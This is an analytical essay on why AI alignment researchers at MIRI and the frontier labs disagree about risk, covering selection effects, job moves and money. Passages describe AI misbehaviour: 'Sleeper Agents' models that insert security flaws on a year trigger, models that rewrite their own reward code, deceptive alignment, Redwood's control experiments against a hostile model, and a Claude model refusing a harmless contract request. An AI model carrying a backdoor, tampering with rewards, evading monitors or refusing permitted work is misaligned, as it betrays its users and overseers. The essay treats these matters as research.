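The organisers did not break down the estimates by employer. One reader complained that the organisers had invited people partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, then given them memos by prominent proponents of those ideas. Another reader listed five schools of thought that the summit might have missed, including those of MIRI, Anthropic and academic machine learning. An attendee replied that two or three of the five had been decently represented.

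AI researchers in general give somewhat lower estimates. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,489 people who answered the question about extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment gave a mean probability of 18% and a median of 10%. About nine in ten of those contacted did not reply, so the results could be heavily biased in either direction.

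A survey of "alignment researchers" can easily reflect the preferences of whoever chose the respondents. CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran one such poll. Its *What is the alignment community thinking* compares 14 researchers with a larger group of forum readers. Most of the 14 worked on risks of extreme suffering, and on average they agreed that such work deserved priority over work on existential risk. The forum readers disagreed by the same margin.

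Staff at the frontier labs are not uniformly optimistic either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and thought many people at OpenAI had not fully absorbed what was at stake, whereas people at Anthropic understood it well. This is one former employee's impression, but if he is right, treating the labs as one group hides a difference between them that may be as interesting as their difference from MIRI.

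### Three explanations for the same gap

Even if MIRI's staff really were far more pessimistic than OpenAI's in 2021, the difference may be because people joined organisations they already agreed with. Someone who thought alignment was hopeless without new theory had good reason to apply to MIRI, and MIRI had good reason to hire them. Selection can also continue after hiring. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whom SMARTmania quotes, said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. If others act the same way, a lab's safety team will gradually lose the people who think its work is useless.

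Alternatively, colleagues and training may have changed people's minds. Four of the FAR AI interviewees thought that too many people in the field don't think for themselves, and one suspected that many defer to others without realising it. Such influence can be rational, since a new employee may hear a good argument or see an experiment that outsiders have not.

A third possibility is that something else led people to both their views and their employers. A logician may enjoy MIRI's problems and also think that a system without a proof is unsafe. An experimentalist may prefer a lab with large models and also expect most faults to be repairable. Each would then hold the same view at a different organisation. Academic discipline is the obvious candidate, but temperament or a belief about how soon powerful AI will arrive could have the same effect.

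These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Views on arrival | Views after several years | People with the same background at different employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People join those they agree with | Already different | Much the same | Still disagree |
| Colleagues and training change views | Similar | Closer to their colleagues' | Disagree more the longer they stay |
| Discipline leads to both | Already different | Much the same | Mostly agree |

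A survey carried out once cannot test most of these predictions, because it captures only the final result. For two organisations, A and B:

gap now = gap on arrival + (change at A − change at B)

The averages for MIRI and OpenAI differed by about 59 points. If their staff had arrived with hypothetical averages of 75% and 25%, 50 points of that gap would have existed before they joined and 9 would have appeared later. If both groups had arrived at a hypothetical 45%, the whole gap would have appeared later. Bensinger would have received the same answers in either case.

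Comparing new staff with experienced staff doesn't establish whether working at a company changes people's views. International Business Times reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, said more senior employees there are generally more concerned. Working there for years may have made them more worried. But the company may also have attracted especially worried people when it was small and hired more widely as it grew, or the less worried may have left sooner. Senior staff might also know more about the models.

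People's memories of their earlier views offer a little evidence. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they now gave a lower probability than in their first year in the field to a well-known scenario in which a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. This counts against the idea that joining the field simply makes people more frightened of the danger Yudkowsky described. But memories of old probabilities are unreliable, and Clarke and his colleagues pointed out that respondents might only have come to think that some other disaster would happen first.

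Agreement among colleagues is weak evidence if they picked up the view from one another, so it matters whether they held it before they became colleagues. If fifty people had each concluded that alignment was very hard before they joined MIRI, their agreement would reflect fifty partly separate judgements, but it would not show how many other people had considered the question and gone elsewhere.

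### Following people when they change jobs

A better study would ask the same people the same questions before and after they moved. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers recruit a large group of people who work on alignment or might do so, and record their training and employers.
2. Every six months they ask how likely it is that current methods, with the improvements people expect, would fail to align the first AI able to take over. They ask separately about misuse and war.
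3. When someone changes employer, they compare the change in that person's answers with the change among similar people who stayed where they were.
4. They check whether the person's views had already begun to move before he or she applied for the new job.

The comparison with people who stayed is needed because new models can change everyone's views at once. Suppose the estimates of people who join a lab fall from 40% to 25% over two years, while those of similar people who stay fall from 40% to 33%. Of the first group's 15-point drop, 7 points would probably have happened anyway, and the other 8 might be due to the move. The fourth step guards against attributing a change to the lab when it came first, as when someone applies to a lab because they have become more optimistic.

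Even this design could not fully separate influence from selection, because something unrecorded might lead a person both to move and to change their mind. Random assignment would help. Training programmes for new safety researchers already place people with mentors. When two mentors from different camps would both suit a newcomer, the organisers could choose between them at random and ask the newcomer about their views a year later.

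The field's small size is another obstacle. If individual changes typically vary by about 20 points, detecting an average effect of 10 points would take roughly 63 people who moved and 63 who did not, by the usual statistical standards. Bensinger's list in 2021 included 17 people from MIRI. There might be enough people to study moves between labs and universities, but almost certainly not enough to study moves into MIRI.

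No published study seems to have followed alignment researchers in this way. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest, since it is due to question the same people for three years. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts by 264 experts and practised forecasters of how much AI would affect society by 2040 with those they had made about nine months earlier. They answered on a scale where each level stands for a more important kind of technology. About 74% stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than one level. These results show that repeated questioning can detect individual changes of mind.

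Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later round of the panel's questions, which included the chance of AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population. This is closer to the subject of alignment than the earlier questions, but it still combines the difficulty of alignment with misuse and other risks. The institute could add a question about alignment itself and record changes of employer, but it would also need to recruit many more people from the labs. When it introduced the panel, only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at one of five leading AI companies.

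## How people moving between organisations mixed the camps

Several prominent alignment researchers have moved between the camps or between rival labs, and most have publicly explained why. They are poor evidence about the average researcher, since there are few of them and they are known partly for having moved. But their careers show in some detail what a person can bring from one employer to the next.

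| Researcher | Moves |
|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Early LessWrong reader; co-founded DeepMind in 2010 |
| Paul Christiano | Early work on MIRI's mathematics; OpenAI, 2017–2021; Alignment Research Center; US government; OpenAI Foundation board, 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain; OpenAI; DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute from April 2024; Resolution, 2026 |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind; OpenAI from 2021; Anthropic from 2024 |
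| Evan Hubinger | OpenAI; MIRI; Anthropic from early 2023 |
| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI from 2017; Redwood Research from mid-2021 |
| Richard Ngo | DeepMind from 2018; OpenAI, 2021–2024; now independent |

### What Legg and Irving brought to DeepMind

Legg took LessWrong's concerns into industry before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes him as an early member of the forum who gave talks about the dangers of human-level AI before he co-founded DeepMind. By the time Ngo arrived in 2018, Hassabis held almost all the executive power, but Legg had recently started two teams, one to work on the safety of human-level AI and one to try to build it. Some of Ngo's friends called the second one the "danger team".

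Both teams struggled to recruit because few people at DeepMind took human-level AI as seriously as Legg did. The safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine-learning background. The other team consisted mostly of engineers, since few research scientists wanted to work on its subject. For a while it developed a huge virtual world called Gaia, where simulated creatures were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, roughly as animals had. Ngo doesn't think the project led to anything.

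Gaia reflected a belief, common among the few people at DeepMind who thought about human-level AI, that a machine needs some kind of body to become intelligent. They paid little attention to OpenAI's first language models. Sebastian Mallaby, whose book *The Infinity Machine* Ngo quotes, credits Irving with changing this. Irving had come from OpenAI and knew it had already developed models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. He couldn't say so openly, but he told his new colleagues they needed to do better.

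Irving also rewrote "Language Is Enough", a paper he had first written at OpenAI, for DeepMind. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a machine with no experience of the physical world. Irving answered that the people who wrote the text had plenty of that experience, and that their writing contained much of what they had learned from it. In 2020 he and a colleague, Jack Rae, began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. Irving then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis later said he had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy.

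Ngo considers Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini, Google's main AI model. If so, an alignment researcher changed DeepMind mostly by bringing it a better way to build capable AI. Mallaby's account may give one man too much credit, because GPT-3 appeared in 2020 and would have been hard for any rival to ignore. DeepMind would probably have turned to language models anyway, perhaps a little later.

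### A theory problem that an experiment found

Geoffrey Irving doesn't fit neatly into either camp. His biography from LawZero, an AI safety non-profit, lists work on computer graphics for Pixar films and a Google Brain project that trained neural networks to prove theorems. At OpenAI, he proposed debate between AI systems. The idea was largely theoretical at first, and an experiment later revealed its worst known flaw.

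Irving told the story in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. He had hired Beth Barnes to run debates at OpenAI with people in place of the AI systems. Two debaters argued about the answer to a physics problem before a judge who did not know it. Barnes found several ways for a dishonest debater to win and changed the rules to stop each one, until she found one she could not stop. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that it probably contained a mistake. The dishonest debater would reply that anyone who had really found a mistake should be able to point to it.

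Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It is easy to describe mathematically, but Irving says nobody has a good solution. More experiments on current models may not help much, because the models' arguments fall apart after a few exchanges, whereas a superintelligence could presumably sustain a debate for hundreds. This is one reason he combines theory with experiments at Resolution. The experiment revealed a problem that the theorists had missed, and the theorists now have to study it for systems that nobody can test.

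Between DeepMind and Resolution, Irving worked for the British government. He explained in *Why I joined AISI* that safety was progressing too slowly compared with AI, and that governments could help companies coordinate to take fewer risks. He also knew that safety research inside a lab speeds up AI development. He thought the benefits often justified this, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day".

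Irving spent most of his time at the institute on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a particular system is safe. They covered models ranging from those too weak to do serious harm to those strong enough for misalignment to be a worry. Yudkowsky's character Coral had recommended much the same thing for passwords, but Irving came to it after years of training models in labs.

### From MIRI to the laboratory

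Hubinger turned one of the security-rigour camp's main worries into a series of experiments. Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, introduces him as a former MIRI research fellow who worked on theory. In 2019 Hubinger and several co-authors coined the term "deceptive alignment" for good behaviour that a system fakes during training to protect its own goal. At the time, nobody had a model capable of this.

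At Anthropic, Hubinger and his colleagues built models with a simpler version of the fault for a study called "Sleeper Agents". They trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to add security flaws if it gave 2024. The bad behaviour survived the standard kinds of safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers searched for prompts that set it off and trained against those, the models seemed to learn to recognise the real trigger more precisely and to behave well the rest of the time.

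A second study, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", tested whether models that learn minor cheating go on to more serious cheating. The researchers first rewarded models for behaviour such as claiming to share users' political opinions. In a small number of later trials, models rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do.

Turning the worry into an experiment also narrowed the question. MIRI wanted to know whether ordinary training would produce a deceptive system. "Sleeper Agents" tested only whether safety training would remove deception that the researchers had put there themselves. The second study comes closer to MIRI's question, but its models had already practised cheating. Still, these experiments made it much harder for a lab to believe that its usual safety training would probably fix a deceptive model.

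In January 2024 Hubinger announced in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that he was starting a team to show by experiment how the company's alignment methods could fail. Security companies have similarly long paid people to attack their own systems. The team brought an idea from MIRI into a frontier lab, but its members now had to produce experimental results.

Shlegeris also moved from MIRI to experimental work, but for a different reason. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, he recalls that by 2021 MIRI had more or less given up on the main project he had worked on there. He began experimental work at Redwood, a non-profit in Berkeley, in the middle of that year, according to Redwood Research's *Buck Shlegeris*. Since MIRI had largely abandoned his old project, the move is only weak evidence that he had changed his mind about how hard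 alignment was.

Redwood began by testing whether it could make a filter extremely reliable even when people were trying to defeat it. A language model continued pieces of fan fiction, and a second model, the filter, had to block any continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for stories that fooled the filter, and the researchers trained it on them. The filter improved somewhat on existing methods. Redwood initially overstated the results, and published a correction after Karnofsky and others complained.

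The team then tried to work out what happens inside neural networks. Shlegeris says he chose this problem partly because he thought he was unusually good at inventing mathematical concepts, which turned out not to be the skill the work needed most. MIRI had also chosen problems to suit people who enjoyed mathematics. Shlegeris now wishes the team had worked like biologists with the first microscope, looking at all sorts of things and reporting what they saw.

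Another habit served Redwood better. Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague, studied how very small models choose between the words "is" and "was" because that choice matters a lot to how well they predict text. Researchers in this field often study whatever part of a model is easiest to explain. Greenblatt found a mass of small rules that corrected one another, with no simple way to summarise them. The team also developed a way to score explanations of a network's behaviour, and several published explanations scored badly. By the end of 2022 Redwood had lost much of its confidence in the whole approach. Shlegeris thinks he and Greenblatt had more "negativity in our hearts" than other researchers, who were happier to look for useful things the methods could still do.

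Redwood later became known for research on AI control. Its researchers assume that a model may be working against its users, and test whether monitoring and restrictions would stop it from doing serious harm. One team plays the hostile model and the other designs the defences. The assumption that the model may be hostile comes from computer security, and the tests use ordinary machine learning methods. Redwood mostly studies models that people might still be able to contain, which would come before the hostile superintelligence that Soares had called a losing game to try to outwit.

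### Splits within the experimental camp

Other moves mostly separated people who agreed about how to do research. The largest of these splits led to the founding of Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team and led the effort to build larger language models, partly because he thought good safety research needed them. According to *What just happened?*, Irving supported this effort and Christiano opposed it. Christiano has since told Ngo that he did not support scaling up GPT-2. OpenAI's alignment researchers therefore disagreed about one of the company's most important decisions well before any of them left.

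Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders left OpenAI because they disagreed with its direction, but they took its methods with them. Ngo notes that Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant closely resembled InstructGPT at OpenAI and Sparrow at DeepMind. The split gave the experimental camp another frontier lab and created a new competitor for staff. Shlegeris remembers Redwood and Anthropic trying to hire the same people in 2021.

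Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left the company in May 2024. OpenAI had set up the team the year before to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. According to *The Breaking Point* (2025), Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May, and on 17 May Leike wrote publicly that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities".

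Leike objected to OpenAI's priorities. He did not say that experiments had failed or that nobody should work at a frontier lab, and he soon joined another one. *Jan Leike*, a profile by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a consistent career. He built an early version of RLHF at DeepMind, worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT at OpenAI, and now co-leads alignment research at Anthropic.

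He also took his larger plan with him. At DeepMind, he had proposed training AI systems to help people judge the work of more capable ones. At OpenAI, this grew into a plan to have AI do alignment research, and Ngo suspects that Leike is one reason Anthropic has pushed so hard in the same direction. The 2024 split badly damaged OpenAI's reputation among people worried about AI, but Leike's work seems to have changed very little.

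Some people who left did become critics of the labs. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and began warning publicly about the company and AI in general. Ngo left the same year and now argues that alignment researchers at all three leading labs helped speed up AI while telling themselves they were making it safer.

Critics like these have an influence that outsiders lack. One reader of Ngo's essay argued that a more far-sighted Kokotajlo would never have joined OpenAI, and so hardly anyone would have noticed him. If that is right, the public hears far more from people who worked at a lab and regretted it than from people who turned the job down. That could make changing one's mind about the labs look more common than it is.

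The silence of other former employees is also hard to interpret, because they may have had criticisms they had agreed not to voice. Christiano confirmed in 2026 that he had signed OpenAI's standard leaving agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company. According to one reader's summary, the agreement also barred people from interfering in OpenAI's relations with its staff and investors, and anyone who revealed the agreement could lose the value of their shares. Christiano rejected parts of that analysis and said he had held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government.

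### Funders and newcomers

Karnofsky, who had criticised MIRI in 2012 and later led its largest funder, sat on Redwood's board with Christiano in 2021. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. Joe Carlsmith, who had written a long report at Open Philanthropy on whether power-seeking AI systems could cause an existential catastrophe, followed in November. Both men brought Anthropic years of experience assessing other people's arguments about AI risk, but their moves left the field with two fewer careful judges outside the labs.

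Training programmes bring in people at the start of their careers. In December 2021 Redwood invited about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of intensive practice in machine learning. Shlegeris says it was mostly meant to help people who already cared about AI safety get jobs and do them well. He thinks many of the participants, perhaps most, now work in the field. One participant, a young trader at a well-known firm, warned the organisers that he was very unlikely to give up his salary, but he now works on safety at an AI company.

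The trader's story suggests that three weeks can change a career, but Shlegeris admits that many of the others would have gone into safety work anyway. A programme can also influence what kind of work newcomers do. Redwood's taught machine learning, so even someone who had absorbed Yudkowsky's arguments beforehand left better prepared for experiments than for proofs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind supervises fellows at MATS, and Greenblatt says he picks out promising projects and gets the fellows to do them. Newcomers may therefore learn a lab's way of working before they have a job at one.

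### Whether anyone's estimate moved

Hubinger is the clearest case of a researcher who changed his methods much more than his beliefs. When he left MIRI for Anthropic, he said the move did not reflect any substantive change in his views on AI safety, and he described his estimate of the risk as on the pessimistic side. He moved because he found language models increasingly frightening and wanted to work closer to them. Almost three years later, he still thought the hardest part of alignment was ahead.

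Irving and Amodei have had the same disagreement for even longer. Irving told 80,000 Hours that they sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that if researchers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, it would keep behaving well in new situations. Irving expected something to change once a model became more capable than people, because none of the training data would come from that level of capability. He has since worked at three other organisations and still holds that view.

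Irving gives the example of Sparrow, which the team had trained to answer factual questions without saying anything racist. When they then taught it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. The interviewer objected that more capable models make fewer mistakes of this kind. Irving replied that a recent Claude model had treated his request for help with a rental contract as an attempted cyberattack and refused it. In the Sparrow example, good behaviour did fail to carry over to a new task. The contract example is weaker support, since excessive caution is not what worries him about superintelligence.

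Irving also suggests that labs might be more optimistic than he is because people who distrust this kind of generalisation tend to leave, an effect he calls "evaporative cooling". His own career fits this, although his other reasons for leaving DeepMind would have been enough on their own.

Ngo changed his mind more than Hubinger or Irving did, but mostly about which research was worth doing. Filan interviewed him in 2022 for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, when Ngo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI. Ngo thought that human-level AI might not require methods very different from existing ones, and he largely relied on a forecast that put it around 2045 or 2050. He already considered alignment a serious problem, and he thought people needed to prepare early because governments had taken decades to respond to climate change. He later turned to agent foundations,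 so his years at two labs did not make him permanently loyal to their way of doing research.

Christiano has moved between theory, experiments and policy more than anyone else here. He posted on LessWrong from 2010 and wrote several papers on agent foundations, then moved to OpenAI and worked on RLHF. In 2018 he argued that AI would transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky expected. He left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center to work on theory again. For a time Shlegeris and Greenblatt believed that the centre might find a good solution to the whole alignment problem within months. It did not, and Christiano later joined the US government to work on testing advanced models.

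In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI when the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety and security. He kept his government post but will take no part there in evaluating models or in anything else that concerns OpenAI. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, put the risk, apparently of people permanently losing control of AI, at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. If the first year passes safely, those figures imply a risk of roughly 6% a year over the following two. He said he gave them only to communicate how large he thinks the problem is.

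His reasoning is now closer to MIRI's in some ways. He thinks AI could take over AI research within several months to several years. In the six months after that, algorithms might improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the transformer. If people then build a superintelligence without much better alignment methods, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. His 2018 argument does not rule out such rapid progress, because steady progress can keep getting faster. But that speed would leave much less time for the cycle of failure and repair that the experimental camp relies on.

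Readers disagreed about how much his views had changed. One remembered him as the field's main optimistic alternative to Yudkowsky. Another thought the statement was stark by his standards, even though a director might be expected to write more cautiously than a private researcher. A third, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, objected to the appointment and resigned from a Berkeley group of safety researchers over it. A fourth thought it reasonable for some people to speak less freely in public to influence powerful institutions.

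Christiano attributed his concern to the recent pace of AI progress, continuing difficulties with alignment and public evidence of AI systems misbehaving. Most of this was visible to anyone, whether or not they had changed jobs. He gave his estimate as he joined the board, so his time there cannot have caused it. If he gives another in a year or two, people will be able to compare the two, but they will have to allow for what new models have done in the meantime.

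## Money, prestige and careers on both sides

A lab researcher who decided that current methods could never align a superintelligence would have a strong reason to give up a well-paid job, and a MIRI researcher who decided that those methods were working would have much less reason to keep his job. These incentives can affect even honest researchers, because people examine unwelcome arguments more strictly than welcome ones, often without noticing.

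Nobody seems to have measured how much money, prestige and career pressures change what alignment researchers believe. Many people in the field say they have seen these pressures influence people, though usually others rather than themselves.

### What a lab can offer

AI labs pay very well by research standards. According to Transformer, the average stipend of a doctoral student in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. Comparing students with employees exaggerates the gap, but the figure also leaves out the shares that OpenAI staff receive. One alignment researcher outside the labs wrote in the discussion of *What just happened?* that he could very likely earn ten times as much in capabilities research.

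Shares may affect people's judgement more than salaries do. Shares gain value when investors expect the company to grow, and a company that could not make its models behave as intended would have trouble growing. An alignment researcher who owns shares therefore has a financial interest in the answer to a scientific question that he is supposed to judge impartially.

Computing power attracts researchers to industry even if they care little about money. According to Transformer, training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no university could afford. David Krueger, who teaches at the University of Montreal, says many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. This belief persists even though some lab employees report having little more access than academics.

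In 2026 an employee of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimated that over half of the people in AI safety, weighted by talent, work at frontier labs. The employee also argued that the labs' incentives strongly influence the field's general sense of how hard alignment is. They gave no headcount, and the weighting depends on whose work they admire. Even if the estimate is right, it shows only how many people are exposed to those incentives.

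Companies also choose which problems their researchers work on. Customers notice when a model lies or ignores instructions, so fixing those faults is good for business. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that companies have much less reason to work on dangers that are hard to see or explain. Lab researchers, whether or not they own shares in their company, therefore see even more of the visible, repairable faults that already encourage optimism.

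Labs also influence what outsiders believe by deciding what their researchers can publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Transformer also quotes a former OpenAI researcher as saying that the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. These complaints are anonymous, but Samuel Marks of Anthropic described a milder version in 2026, when he wrote that he was publishing less than before. Some of his work was too routine to publish, some would have revealed company secrets, and some was commercially valuable enough that he would have had to argue with colleagues about releasing it.

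Someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 recalled that the company guided researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and to say that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design. Changing this took months of internal argument, with resistance coming from middle layers of the organisation. Supporting safety work later became good for a person's standing there.

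A lab can gain by warning of danger. Transformer describes companies that warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people to build the technology. Such a company benefits if the public thinks that AI is dangerous and that the company can handle it. Commercial pressure therefore favours the belief that alignment is difficult enough to need a well-funded lab but not so difficult that the lab should stop.

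### Ngo's account of what went wrong

Ngo's essay *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, is the most detailed argument that such pressures misled alignment researchers. He argues that people who set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities did the opposite, and that nobody held them to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

Ngo's account starts with alignment work turning into product work. In 2021 John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, was working on WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman presenting it as alignment research, arguing roughly that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined. A member of the team later described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Ngo makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's early work on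 a helpful and harmless assistant. As he reads it, the company invented a new kind of product to have something to align.

The paper *Safetywashing* tested safety benchmarks, and one of its researchers reported in the same discussion that about half were highly correlated with general capability. A company could improve its score on such a benchmark just by training a more capable model.

Ngo argues that people usually justified this work to themselves by asking what difference they were making compared with a world in which they did something else. Nobody can observe that other world, so it is easy to imagine one that makes the work look good. In 2022, people who worried about alignment were helping to build chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Each group could say that others would build them anyway, although those others were often alignment researchers too.

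Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument that it may be safer to make easy improvements to AI now, because someone could otherwise make them all at once later and AI would then advance dangerously fast. He objects that people used this reasoning to defend speeding up whatever they happened to work on, and assumed that something else would limit progress. He recalls Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman also wanted to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would increase the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had misled him about his motives, and that he himself had been avoiding that thought.

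A reader defended a more careful version of the argument, in which AI that reaches a dangerous level early does so while the world has fewer chips, and so should improve more slowly from then on. People would have more months to study nearly dangerous systems, though those months would come sooner. This is coherent, but it doesn't show that the extra months are worth the lost years. Another reader thought the timing had turned out badly, because AI might begin to automate AI research just as spending on chips was growing fastest.

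Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from the years when Christiano worked there. He thinks that because of this silence, Christiano's reputation for careful thought made the company's whole strategy look better. Ngo says he did no better himself. He once downvoted a forum post about the community's reluctance to challenge AI companies, apparently because he feared alienating OpenAI.

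Some of the people who stayed silent in public had objected in private. A researcher who had been on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team replied that they had told everyone involved that the honesty argument for WebGPT was poor. That makes it less likely that everyone at OpenAI was fooling themselves, but it didn't help outsiders decide whether to trust the company.

In his history, Ngo originally criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back OpenAI's paper on scaling laws. Ngo withdrew the claim after one reader replied that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

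The projects, the people who worked on them and the products that followed are mostly on record, but the claim that these people were rationalising is an inference. Ngo admits he cannot prove it by weighing the harms of their work against the benefits, because such comparisons are too hard to make. He proposes that the community treat appeals to them as rationalisation unless the person has already shown a lot of integrity, for example by publicly criticising an employer. One reader objected that this would shut out people who were honestly trying to work out the effects of their actions, and the objection seems right. Ngo's rule might make the field more trustworthy, but it cannot show whether a particular argument is wrong. His own charge that the community achieved the opposite of its aim also depends on such a comparison.

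Some of the evidence is also hard to explain by simple self-interest. Christiano and Jacob Hilton, who had worked on WebGPT, both left OpenAI for the small Alignment Research Center, though Ngo answers that a few years at a lab already provide most of the money and prestige. Amodei has said that Anthropic had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out but did not release it for fear of speeding up the race. Ngo gives Anthropic credit for this, although one reader wanted confirmation from someone with less at stake.

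### How much RLHF helped ChatGPT

The argument over incentives often focuses on RLHF, which was the empirical-iteration camp's best-known alignment method and part of the most successful AI product of its time. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his own part in that research. He wrote that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in what might go wrong if someone did. He wanted to get the simple version working and use its failures to motivate better methods, such as debate, which rely on much of the same machinery. He also said progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment.

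Christiano accepted that his defence would be much weaker if training on human judgements could never work, but he did not believe that. He thought existing arguments made it plausible that models would become deceptive despite simple countermeasures, but were not strong enough to justify putting the probability at 90% rather than 50%. His belief that he had done the right thing at OpenAI therefore rested partly on his estimate of how hard alignment is. The same is true of most people who work on alignment at a lab, which is why it is so difficult for them to judge impartially how hard alignment is.

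In the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the defence. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about two months earlier. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, faster than any earlier consumer application.

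Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it to imitate good conversations instead of using RLHF. He gave three other reasons for its success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users, made it easy for anyone to try, and released it when the public did not yet realise how good language models had become. He also wrote that Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would mostly help to sell AI.

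Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they defined their terms. Habryka was counting $200 billion to $500 billion of yearly investment in AI, so his $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. Christiano readily accepted that, and guessed that if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. Habryka thought this money would speed up powerful AI perhaps three to five times as much as most AI investment. In a later footnote to his post, Christiano guessed that he was among the hundred people who had done most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but not among the top ten, and that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

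The closest thing to a controlled test was a comparison between two OpenAI models. One learned to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and its successor used full reinforcement learning against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the successor was only modestly better, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which alarmed users with its hostility and had apparently not had RLHF. His argument relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

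When Ngo reopened the dispute in 2026, he cited OpenAI's finding that people preferred a small InstructGPT model to a version of GPT-3 more than a hundred times larger. He described the larger model as trained by imitation. But OpenAI had used the original GPT-3, which had no such training, so the result doesn't show whether RLHF beats imitation. Beth Barnes, who had worked with Irving at OpenAI, also told Ngo that the small model was probably overfitted to the people judging it. Ngo conceded that allowing for this might greatly reduce the advantage.

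RLHF clearly made language models more useful, but it is much less clear how much sooner it made them profitable. Christiano and Habryka were both estimating the effects of decisions they cared about. Their figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because Christiano's estimate of a few days was for his own contribution, while Habryka was mostly talking about ChatGPT as a whole.

### Why restraint is rare

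Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that people get almost no credit for things they decide not to do. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed why language models needed space to write out their thinking and how to build software around them that let them act as agents. Both ideas later became standard. The group thought the ideas would speed up capabilities, so it wrote nothing about them and worked on theory instead. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, though its funding has improved in 2026. Kulveit thinks a version of the group that had pursued the ideas might have become larger, richer and more famous.

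Claims of restraint are also hard to check, since anyone can say they kept a brilliant idea secret. One reader suggested publishing a hash of each idea and revealing the idea once someone else had found it. Another had considered this but gave up, because proving that an idea had been any good would have required the writing, and perhaps the experiments, that he was trying to avoid.

Kulveit doubts that people at labs think they are trading safety for money. He expects their beliefs to shift until their work seems harmless or even helpful, and he thinks clever people just find more sophisticated justifications. If he is right, asking lab researchers whether pay influences them will reveal very little.

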